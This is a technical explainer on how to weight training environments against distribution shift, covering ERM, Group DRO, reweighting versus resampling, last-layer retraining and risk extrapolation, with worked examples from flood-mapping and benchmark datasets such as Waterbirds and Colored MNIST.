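# Weighting training environments for out-of-distribution robustness

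## Training environments, weights and risk on unseen distributions

Engineers often train a machine-learning model on data from several sources and then use it on a source that was absent from training. For example, they might train a diagnostic model on patients from a few hospitals and use it in another, or train a wildlife classifier on pictures from one set of camera traps and use it on pictures from new ones. Because the sources differ and seldom supply equal amounts of data, engineers have to decide how much each source should count in training or accept a default.

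Flood mapping is a small example. Sen1Floods11, a public data set, holds satellite images of eleven floods from 2016 to 2019, with water marked by hand on 446 image tiles. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods*, trained a U-Net, a standard network for labelling pixels, on 252 tiles from ten of the floods and held out the eleventh, in Bolivia. They measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels marked as water in both the model's output and the reference map, divided by the number marked as water in either. The network scored 0.856 on new tiles from the ten training floods and 0.795 on Bolivia. Qiao and Peng (2023), in *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, held out the same flood in a different set-up and found a drop of almost the same size,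 from 0.489 to 0.430. But Bolivia has only 15 tiles, and the 95% interval around Farajpoor and Narimani's score there runs from 0.685 to 0.867, which includes their score on new tiles from the other ten floods.

### Environments, risk and the target

An environment is a source of data with its own probability distribution $P_e$ over inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$. Here each flood is one environment. Papers also use the words group and domain. A loss function $\ell$ scores a single prediction, higher being worse, and the risk of a model $f$ on environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

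$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, so the average loss on a sample of $n_e$ examples, written $\hat R_e(f)$, stands in for it.

Qiao and Peng state the target as a minimax problem over the family of all environments, seen and unseen:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f)$$

The goal is to choose the model whose maximum risk across environments is lowest. But the environment with the highest risk may have no training data, in which case this maximum risk cannot be estimated.

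Some researchers minimise the average risk instead. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, treat environments as random draws from a distribution and minimise the expected risk on the next draw. The average can differ widely from the result on a single environment. When Farajpoor and Narimani left each flood out of training in turn, the U-Net's mean score on the omitted flood was 0.777, but its score on Paraguay was 0.522. Li and colleagues relate the average to the risk on a new environment with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. With probability at least 0.9, the risk on a new environment is no higher than the average plus three standard deviations of the risk across environments, but this bound may not hold for up to one environment in ten.

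Training needs an objective that a computer can evaluate, and a common one is a weighted sum over the $m$ training environments,

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e \hat R_e(f), \qquad q_e\ge 0,\quad \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e=1.$$

The possible weight vectors $q$ form a simplex. With three environments, it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one environment. The weights also define a mixture distribution, $\sum_e q_e P_e$, which is sampled by picking environment $e$ with probability $q_e$ and then drawing an example from $P_e$. A model's risk on the mixture is the weighted sum of its risks on the individual environments, so choosing the weights is equivalent to choosing which mixture to train for.

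A robust method minimises the highest expected loss over an uncertainty set, a set of distributions that might occur at test time, rather than the expected loss on a single mixture. The set can include every distribution within some distance of the training data, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that this can produce overly pessimistic models, which guard against implausible cases. They use all mixtures of the training environments instead. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its environments, so it never exceeds the loss on the worst environment. Their method, Group DRO, therefore minimises the loss on the worst environment.

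### The weights nobody chose

Standard training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the examples and minimises their average loss. With $n$ examples in total, this average equals $\sum_e (n_e/n)\hat R_e(f)$, so ERM also weights the environments, each by its share of the examples.

Suppose environment A supplies 900 examples and environment B 100, and that training has to choose between two models with these (invented) risks:

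| | Risk on A | Risk on B | Average under ERM's weights (0.9, 0.1) | Average under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks Model 1, which fails on half of the data from environment B. Model 2 has the lower weighted risk once B's weight exceeds 0.25. B's weight was 0.1 only because less data was collected there.

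The weights in the flood data are accidental in the same way. The United States flood supplies 41 of the 252 training tiles and the Nigerian flood 10, so their shares are 16% and 4%, regardless of which is the better guide to Bolivia. These shares only approximate the weights in the loss, which averages over labelled pixels rather than tiles. About a third of the pixels in the Ghana tiles have no label, so if Ghana's training tiles are typical of the event, its share falls from 12% of the tiles to about 9% of the labelled pixels.

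Weighting training environments equally can favor a model with a higher worst-case error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives a toy example with two models, one with error 0.3 on every environment and the other with error 0 on half of them and 0.5 on the rest. The second has a lower average error, 0.25, but a higher worst-case error, 0.5. For the first model to have the lower weighted average, the environments where the second has error 0.5 would need more than 60% of the total weight.

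The name ERM sometimes refers to weighting environments equally rather than by their share of the samples. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that "ERM" in DomainBed, a widely used benchmark suite, draws the same number of examples from every environment at each step, which makes the weights equal. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), on predicting adverse events in intensive care, defines ERM as the plain average of the hospitals' losses and adds that this matches pooled training only when the hospitals have equal sample sizes. A reported gain over ERM may therefore be a gain over equal weighting or over weighting by sample share.

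### Three ways to apply weights

The direct way to give environment $e$ the weight $q_e$ is to multiply the loss of each of its examples by $q_e n/n_e$ and train on the pooled data. For equal weights the factor becomes $n/(m\,n_e)$, the form that *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) uses for patient groups. In the flood data, equal weights would multiply the loss of each Nigerian tile by 2.52 and that of each American tile by 0.61.

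Changing the sampling rates has the same aim. The training program first picks an environment with probability $q_e$ and then an example from it, so examples from small environments are drawn repeatedly. Kumar and Rose show that copying examples until every group is as large as the largest gives the same expected objective as weighting the losses. A cruder version discards examples from the large environments until all environments are the same size.

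Resampling examples and multiplying their losses by weights are equal in expectation but can give different results in practice. Training moves in small, noisy steps, and *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) traces the advantage of resampling to how those steps behave. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) relays an earlier finding that, in networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data, discarding majority examples can lower minority error where multiplying the minority's losses fails. A remark by Sagawa and colleagues helps explain the failure: a network that fits every training example has almost no loss left in any environment, so changing the weights barely changes the total. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats discarding,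 resampling and multiplying as separate procedures.

The third way is to drop an environment, which sets its weight to zero and divides the total weight among the others. Farajpoor and Narimani's leave-one-out runs measure how this affects performance on the dropped flood. They scored the same 90 test tiles twice, first with a U-Net trained on all ten floods and then, for each tile, with one that had never seen that tile's flood. The score fell from 0.856 to 0.847. Because this drop is small, much of the gap between Bolivia and the familiar floods in the opening example may come from Bolivia being a hard flood to map, more than from its being new. The second score is slightly inflated, since the learning rate had been tuned on data that included the excluded floods.

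Dropping an environment can also help if the bias its data add outweighs the reduction in variance. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) describes how additional samples reduce the variance of estimates, while samples from a source unlike the target bias them. If losses vary equally in all environments, the variance of the weighted sum is proportional to $\sum_e q_e^2/n_e$, which is smallest at ERM's sample shares. With equal weights on the ten floods, the estimate is as precise as an unweighted average over about 204 tiles, compared with 252 under ERM. With all the weight on Nigeria, it is as precise as an average over 10 tiles.

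Whether rebalancing helps depends on how the environments differ. Kumar and Rose simulated two groups of patients 1,000 times per setting. When features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups, one model was best for everybody and rebalancing only added noise. Multiplying losses and oversampling both ranked patients in the under-represented group more accurately by risk when the relation differed between groups.

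### New proportions and new environments

Papers often treat subpopulation shift and domain shift as one problem. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten data sets with naturally occurring shifts, separates them by writing both the training and the test distribution as mixtures of environments. In subpopulation shift, every test environment also appears in training, and only the proportions change. In domain shift, which *WILDS* studies under the name domain generalisation, none of the test environments appear in training.

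An agency that used the flood model mainly on more images of the Nigerian flood would face subpopulation shift. Using it on the Bolivian flood would involve domain shift. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) also examines domain shift, testing a model trained on Sen1Floods11 on 19 earlier and later floods that don't overlap the original eleven in place or time. Mixed cases are common. For example, one WILDS data set tests whether a model can classify land use in satellite images from regions included in its training data but from years that were not.

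Under subpopulation shift, the test distribution is a mixture of the training environments, so some weight vector reproduces it exactly, and the risk on any test mixture is at most the risk on the worst training environment. Under domain shift there may be no such vector, and the guarantee no longer holds. Jeong, Kahng and Kim note in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that Group DRO does not allow for shifts beyond the convex hull of the training environments. Koh and colleagues typically report the error on the worst environment for subpopulation shift and the average error for new environments, so a method can look strong on one measure and ordinary on the other.

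### What a method may know

Weighting by environment requires knowing which environment each training example came from. Group DRO needs these environment labels during training but not at test time, when the model receives only the input.

A method may also use a map of how the environments relate. Qiao and Peng use one in which American states are neighbours if they share a border. Where no such map exists, they build one from the data. The map of states also includes states without training data, so it can provide information about the target that the training examples lack.

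Unlabelled data from the target are more informative still. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, distinguishes domain adaptation, which may train on unlabelled target data, from domain generalisation, which may not. Some methods are close to the boundary, such as LADDER, from *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It trains a separate classifier for each environment, then measures how far a batch of unlabelled target inputs is from each environment in visual style. It gives the nearest few environments weights that decrease exponentially with distance and sets the rest to zero. It then uses these weights to average the trained classifiers' outputs, rather than to weight training losses. A flood agency could use such a method once the satellite had passed over, but could not set the weights beforehand.

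Tuning is a less obvious way for information about the test environment to leak into training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that choosing ERM's settings on the test environment raised its average accuracy over seven data sets from 67.0% to 68.9%. When all methods were tuned by the same rule, none beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point. Tuning on the test environment can therefore affect accuracy more than the choice of method does.

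### Why every method adds an assumption

No choice of weights protects a model against arbitrary test distributions. For every classifier, there is an environment where the right answer always differs from the prediction, so the classifier's error there is 100%. If the family of environments includes all distributions, every classifier therefore has the same worst-case error, and all are equally good by the minimax criterion.

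The same problem arises in milder cases. Suppose there is a third invented environment, C, on which Model 1 has risk 0.15 and Model 2 has risk 0.60. Model 1 now has the lower worst-case risk, 0.50 against 0.60, so the extra weight on B that favoured Model 2 did harm. If the two risks on C are swapped, Model 2 is better again. The data from A and B are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the extra weight on B will help or harm.

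Some assumption must therefore link the unseen environments to the seen ones, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that nobody can test it in advance. Li and colleagues assume that old and new environments are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, their bound on ERM's excess risk has two parts. The first shrinks as the total number of examples grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of environments grows, so adding more tiles from the same ten floods would not reduce it. Jiang and colleagues assume smoothness, meaning that the difference between two environments' prediction rules is at most a constant times the distance between the environments' style distributions. Qiao and Peng assume that training environments that are central in the graph also strongly influence unseen ones.

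## Weighting by the worst loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, moving weight towards the environments where the loss is high.

### From the worst environment to a set of weights

The objective has two equivalent forms:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e} \hat R_e(f) \;=\; \min_f \; \max_{q} \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e \hat R_e(f)$$

They agree because no mixture has a higher loss than its worst environment, so the weighted sum is largest when that environment has all the weight. Model 1 in the earlier example had risks of 0.10 on A and 0.50 on B. Equal weights give a combined risk of 0.30, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.42, and putting all the weight on B gives 0.50. Group DRO therefore scores Model 1 at 0.50 and Model 2 at 0.20, and picks Model 2 whether B supplied 100 examples or 10,000.

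The obvious procedure is to find the worst environment at each step and train on it alone. But another environment may then become the worst, and training can swing back and forth. Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each step, and they changed the weights gradually instead, with an exponentiated-gradient update:

$$q_e^{(t)}=\frac{q_e^{(t-1)}\exp\left(\eta \hat R_e(f^{(t-1)})\right)}{\sum_{j} q_j^{(t-1)}\exp\left(\eta \hat R_j(f^{(t-1)})\right)}$$

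In each round, the training program measures the loss on every environment, multiplies each weight by the exponential of the step size $\eta$ times that loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. In practice the losses come from small batches of examples. Two rounds with invented losses and $\eta=1$ look like this:

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | New weight on A | New weight on B |
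|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Round 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 2.72 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Round 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 2.01 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Between the rounds, the model improved on B and got worse on A because B had more than two thirds of the weight. The weights depend on the losses summed over all rounds so far, so they respond slowly. If A became the worse environment in round 3, with a loss of 0.60 to B's 0.50, B's weight would fall only to 0.73.

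For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the averaged model's worst-case loss approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The update adds less than 5% to the running time of an epoch (one pass through the training data).

### One weight per environment

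Researchers had tried robust reweighting before Group DRO, often with a separate weight for every example. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that in classification, such per-example weighting tends to produce the same classifier as ERM.

The reason is easiest to see when the loss just counts errors. The worst reweighting puts as much weight as the rules allow on the misclassified examples. If weights can at most triple, a model with 10% errors has a worst-case error of 30%, and one with 12% has 36%. The order of the models doesn't change, so the model with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Once a third of the predictions are wrong, the worst-case error is 100% and the criterion no longer separates models. Training uses smoother losses. For these, Hu and colleagues show that the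 robust objective has the same stationary points as ERM with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

To fix this, Hu and colleagues gave all the examples in a group the same weight, so that reweighting can only change the groups' proportions. They compared the methods on the Adult data set, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using linear classifiers and treating the two income classes as groups. The error under the worst allowed proportions was 30.4% both for ERM and with a free weight for every example, and 19.1% with one weight per group. The ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. Grouping by class lowered the worst-case error on seven of eight data sets. They kept the proportions within a set distance of those in the training data, whereas Group DRO allows any proportions.

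### Group DRO on three data sets

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO in 2019 on three tasks where a misleading cue predicts the right answer for most training examples. They built the first dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most of its waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have both such a word and a second sentence that follows from the first.

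Each combination of cue and answer counted as an environment, and all of them occurred in training, so these are tests of subpopulation shift. The networks were ResNet50 (a standard image classifier) and BERT (a language model). The table gives worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy of any group, as a percentage.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
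| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

At the usual settings, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so there was almost no loss left for the weights to act on. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement at these settings. That is roughly true of CelebA and MultiNLI, but their own figures show a rise of 17 points on Waterbirds.

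Regularisation, meaning any restraint on how closely a network fits its training data, changed the results. One form was an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the network's parameters to the loss. This penalty was 10,000 times stronger than usual on Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger on CelebA. The other form was early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs. A network restrained in either way cannot fit every example, so the weights determine which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the training examples in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

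Comparing the two methods under the same regularisation overstates the benefit of Group DRO, because regularisation lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds with early stopping, ERM reaches 6.7% and Group DRO 86.0%, a gap of 79 points. But an engineer without Group DRO would keep the usual settings, under which ERM reaches 60.0%, so the practical gain is 26 points. Measured this way, the gain is 47 points on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

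Small groups caused a further problem. Even under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group fell by 15.4 points between training and test, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term for group size:

$$\min_f \; \max_e \left\{\hat R_e(f)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_e}}\right\}$$

The constant $C$ has to be tuned, and the best value on Waterbirds was 2. At that value, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land, but it would add only 0.04 for a group of 3,000. Because the term does not depend on the model, adding it to an average loss would not affect training, but adding it inside a maximum affects which group counts as the worst. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one percentage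 point.

### When weights change what a network learns

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that weights can lose their effect in networks that fit all their training data. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights clearly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but there was no clear relation after 1,000 epochs. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting points, though the first figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which tends to raise agreement. Flipping 5% of the training labels, so that the two classes overlapped, did not restore the effect.

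Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that this must happen in some models with more parameters than training examples. A linear model with three parameters, all starting at zero, illustrates their argument. It has two training examples: the input (1, 0, 0) with answer 1, and the input (0, 1, 0) with answer 2. With a squared loss, the first example changes only the first parameter and the second example changes only the second, so the third stays at zero. Training ends at (1, 2, 0) for any positive weights on the examples.

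The weights do affect how fast the model converges. With a step size of 1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the second parameter is 1.30 after ten steps and 2.00 after a hundred. With equal weights, it reaches 2.00 within ten steps. The choice between these weightings therefore changes the final model if training stops at step ten, but not if it runs for a hundred steps.

The general proof works the same way. Every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and if those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the answers exactly. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks and to weights that change during training, as in Group DRO, provided each weight converges to a positive value.

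Classification needs a different argument, because the usual loss approaches zero as the parameters grow but never reaches it. When a linear classifier separates the training data, its parameters keep growing while their direction converges to the one that gives the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest examples. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this process for weighted losses in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Zhai and colleagues extended the result for linear models to changing weights.

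These results help explain why Sagawa and colleagues needed such strong penalties. Zhai and colleagues show that if a wide network trained with an L2 penalty still reaches a squared training loss below some small $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. So a penalty has to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably before the weights matter. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, though dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

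The proofs don't cover discarding examples, because they require positive weights and discarding sets the weights to zero. The network no longer has to fit the discarded examples, so it can converge to a different solution. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

The theory assumes very long training, but few engineers train that long. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, a 2026 analysis of training dynamics, notes that even linear models approach the widest-margin boundary exponentially slowly. In Byrd and Lipton's own test on a language task, BERT took more than 100 epochs to lose the effect of extreme weights, while engineers usually fine-tune it for three or four.

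The effect of weights also depends on the network's design. Byrd and Lipton found that weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs in a ResNet with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but had none once they removed batch normalisation. This may partly explain why Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds with a network that fit the training data perfectly. But Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA with the same kind of network.

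### Balancing and last-layer retraining

If regularisation does so much of the work, fixed equal weights might do nearly as well as weights that follow the loss. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by sampling every group equally often, with the penalty and stopping time tuned for each method. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
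| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling accounts for 24 of the 28 points that Group DRO gained over ERM on Waterbirds, and for 36 of the 41 on CelebA. The remaining gaps are between one and a half and two times the combined standard error, which is weak evidence that Group DRO does better than equal sampling. The case for weighting by the loss is much stronger on MultiNLI, where equal sampling did worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rarest group there.

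Better fixed weights might exist, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem, because it requires running something like Group DRO. For convex losses, some fixed weighting always has the Group DRO solution among its minimisers. For other losses, there may be no such weighting. For example, if three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two environments, Group DRO picks the third. No fixed weights do, because one environment must have at least half the weight, and the model with zero loss there has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the third model.

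Another approach is to train the whole network with ERM and then refit only its last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often cannot fit all the examples, and balancing the groups can then change the result. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the loss weights for the last layer in this case.

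Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a well-known version of last-layer retraining. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, compared it with Group DRO over three runs. On Waterbirds, DFR had a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% against Group DRO's 90.6%, but a higher average accuracy, 97.0% against 92.7%. DFR's worst-group accuracy was much lower than Group DRO's on CelebA (80.7% against 89.3%) and on a set of handwritten digits whose colour misleads the model (59.8% against 73.1%).

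*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly found that Group DRO generally corrected models more strongly than DFR but took longer to train. On one artificial data set, Group DRO raised accuracy in the minority groups from nearly zero to about 50% but lowered it in the majority groups.

### Steadier weights

The exponential update depends on the measured loss, so noise in the loss also changes the weights. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju et al., 2026) points out that a small batch may contain few or no examples from a group, so the group's measured loss fluctuates. The paper also objects that the update leaves some weight on every group, however easy, and that raising one group's weight must lower the others.

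The method keeps a running average of each group's loss and divides it by the average over the groups in the batch to get a relative loss. It then replaces the exponential update with one based on Tsallis entropy, which generalises the entropy behind the exponential update. In the simplest version, the update adds $\eta$ times each group's relative loss to its weight, subtracts the same amount from all the weights, and sets any negative result to zero. With three equally weighted groups, relative losses of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, and $\eta=0.6$, the new weights are 0, 0.32 and 0.68. The exponential update would give 0.22, 0.32 and 0.46.

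For the training loss, the method converts these weights into multipliers between 1 and a chosen ceiling, so the easiest group does not drop out. Only groups with more than an equal share of the weight get a multiplier above 1. With a ceiling of 2 and the simplest scaling, the multipliers here are 1, 1 and 1.52. The final loss divides by the sum of the multipliers, so for groups of equal size the shares are 0.28, 0.28 and 0.43. The easier groups lose much less weight than before, but they still lose some, even though Fodeh and colleagues present the multipliers as a way to avoid this.

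They fine-tuned four Llama language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups came from the labels, such as shared decision-making, so the test again used groups that occur in training. Standard Group DRO lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.9 points for the main labels on the three smaller models. The new method improved the labels on all four models, with an average F1 score 1.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than standard Group DRO.

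### Outliers

Smoothing does not help with examples whose loss stays high because their labels are wrong. Any method that gives more weight to higher losses will favour these examples, and it can also favour an entire environment with noisy labels. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) removes suspect examples before looking for the hardest ones. With 100 equally weighted examples, a trimming level of 5% and a target of 10%, the method drops the five with the highest losses and then minimises the average loss over the worst tenth of the rest. It weights individual examples and needs no group labels.

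That description fits losses that are a sum over examples. Kim and colleagues work with survival models, which predict how long patients will live. Each patient's term in the loss depends on the other patients still under observation, so they adjust the trimming and the reweighting together by gradient steps. In a simulation with 3,000 patients, 8% of the training data came from a minority group and 2% were outliers. In the worse-served group, a standard model ranked about 55% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, and their model ranked about 70% correctly. Without trimming, their method's results fluctuated widely during training.

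On breast-cancer data with artificial outliers, the linear model's worst-group score was 0.613, up from 0.574 with an earlier robust method. On a second medical data set the gain was 0.005, far smaller than the spread between runs. Trimming also risks discarding rare patients whom the model serves badly, because they can produce high losses, as wrong labels can. In the simulation, the minority was larger than the 5% that the method could trim, but the method might have removed a smaller minority entirely.

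### Uncertainty within an environment

Group DRO takes the training examples from an environment as a fair picture of it. With 56 images of waterbirds on land, they may not be. Two recent methods therefore guard against a whole set of distributions around each environment:

$$\min_f \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e \; \max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_e)\le \epsilon_e} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

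Here $\hat P_e$ is the sample from environment $e$, and $W$ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein set includes distributions with slightly different examples, whereas reweighting can only use existing ones.

Jo and colleagues apply the changes to the network's last internal representation of each image, and take one gradient step to find a harmful change. The allowed distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_e}$, the same scaling as in the size adjustment above, so small groups get the most protection. To test the method, they altered the rarest group between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. In the coloured digits, the rare group's images were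 upright in training and on their side in the test. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | Group DRO, original test | Jo and colleagues, original test | Group DRO, altered test | Jo and colleagues, altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 89.3 | 90.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Coloured digits | 73.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 71.8 |

The two methods score almost the same on the original tests. On CelebA, glasses lowered Group DRO's score by 30 points, and the new method recovered 12 of them. The change also made Waterbirds harder, since Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original test once the labels were corrected. Without that correction, the task seems to get easier after the change, but only because the original data label three species of landbird as waterbirds.

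Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, change the input data itself and take 100 gradient steps per example, which requires much more computation. They used the Adult data with six groups, one for each combination of race and income class, and trained on a sample with equal numbers at every level of education. On test data with the natural mix of education levels, worst-group accuracy was 0.08 for ERM, 0.56 for Group DRO and 0.61 for their method, with a spread between runs of about 0.04 to 0.06 for the last two. When they varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%, Group DRO scored about 0.40 to 0.45 and their method 0.60 to 0.63. Their method's scores in this second test use the best-performing setting of its penalty, which an engineer would have to choose without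 seeing the test results.

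## How worst-loss weighting fares on unseen environments

Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training environments, and it has usually done no better than ERM on new hospitals, camera traps and countries.

### What the guarantee covers

If an unseen environment mixes the training environments in proportions $q$, a model's risk there is

$$R_q(f)=\sum_{e} q_e\,\mathbb{E}_{P_e}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]=\sum_{e} q_e R_e(f)\;\le\;\max_e R_e(f).$$

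The equality holds because an expectation is linear in the distribution. Neither step depends on the type of model or the shape of the loss. But the bound applies to true risks, and the loss measured on a small environment can be well below the true risk.

Colored MNIST, a test built from handwritten digits, has examples inside and outside the bound. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The labels are noisy, so a model that classifies by shape is right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green. Green digits have the label for 5 to 9, and red digits the label for 0 to 4, 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the other. A model that classifies by colour alone therefore has error rates of 20% and 10%.

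An unseen environment where colour matches the label 85% of the time is an equal mixture of the two training environments, where it matches 80% and 90% of the time. The colour model's error in this mixture is 15%, below its worst training error of 20%. In the test environment, colour matches the label only 10% of the time, which no mixture of the training environments can produce, and the colour model's error is 90%. Group DRO still selects the colour model over the shape model, because the shape model's error is 25% in every environment, which is higher than the colour model's worst training error.

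### Negative weights

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) proposed REx, which allows negative weights as long as the weights sum to one. The test environment in Colored MNIST is a combination of the two training environments with weights of 8 and −7. Its share of matching colours is 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, and the colour model's error on it is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%.

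The minimax form of REx, MM-REx, minimises the worst combination in which no weight is below $-\alpha$:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e q_e=1\\ q_e\ge-\alpha}}\;\sum_{e} q_e \hat R_e(f)=(1+m\alpha)\max_e \hat R_e(f)-\alpha\sum_{e}\hat R_e(f)$$

The worst combination gives every environment the minimum weight, $-\alpha$, and adds the remaining $1+m\alpha$ to the one with the highest loss. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives Group DRO. With error rates as losses, the objective is $0.20+0.1\alpha$ for the colour model and 0.25 for the shape model, so the shape model has the lower value once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5.

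Krueger and colleagues found a second form, V-REx, simpler and more stable. It adds a penalty on the variance of the losses across environments:

$$\sum_{e}\hat R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\left(\hat R_1(f),\dots,\hat R_m(f)\right)$$

The colour model's losses sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape model's losses sum to 0.50 and have zero variance, so it has the lower V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds 80. In both forms, the training loss may have to rise. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, V-REx lowered training accuracy from ERM's 87.4% to 71.5% but raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 68.7%. Group DRO reached a test accuracy of 22.3%, and a model trained on greyscale digits reached 73.0%. Krueger and colleagues note that some of these test accuracies come from tuning on the test set.

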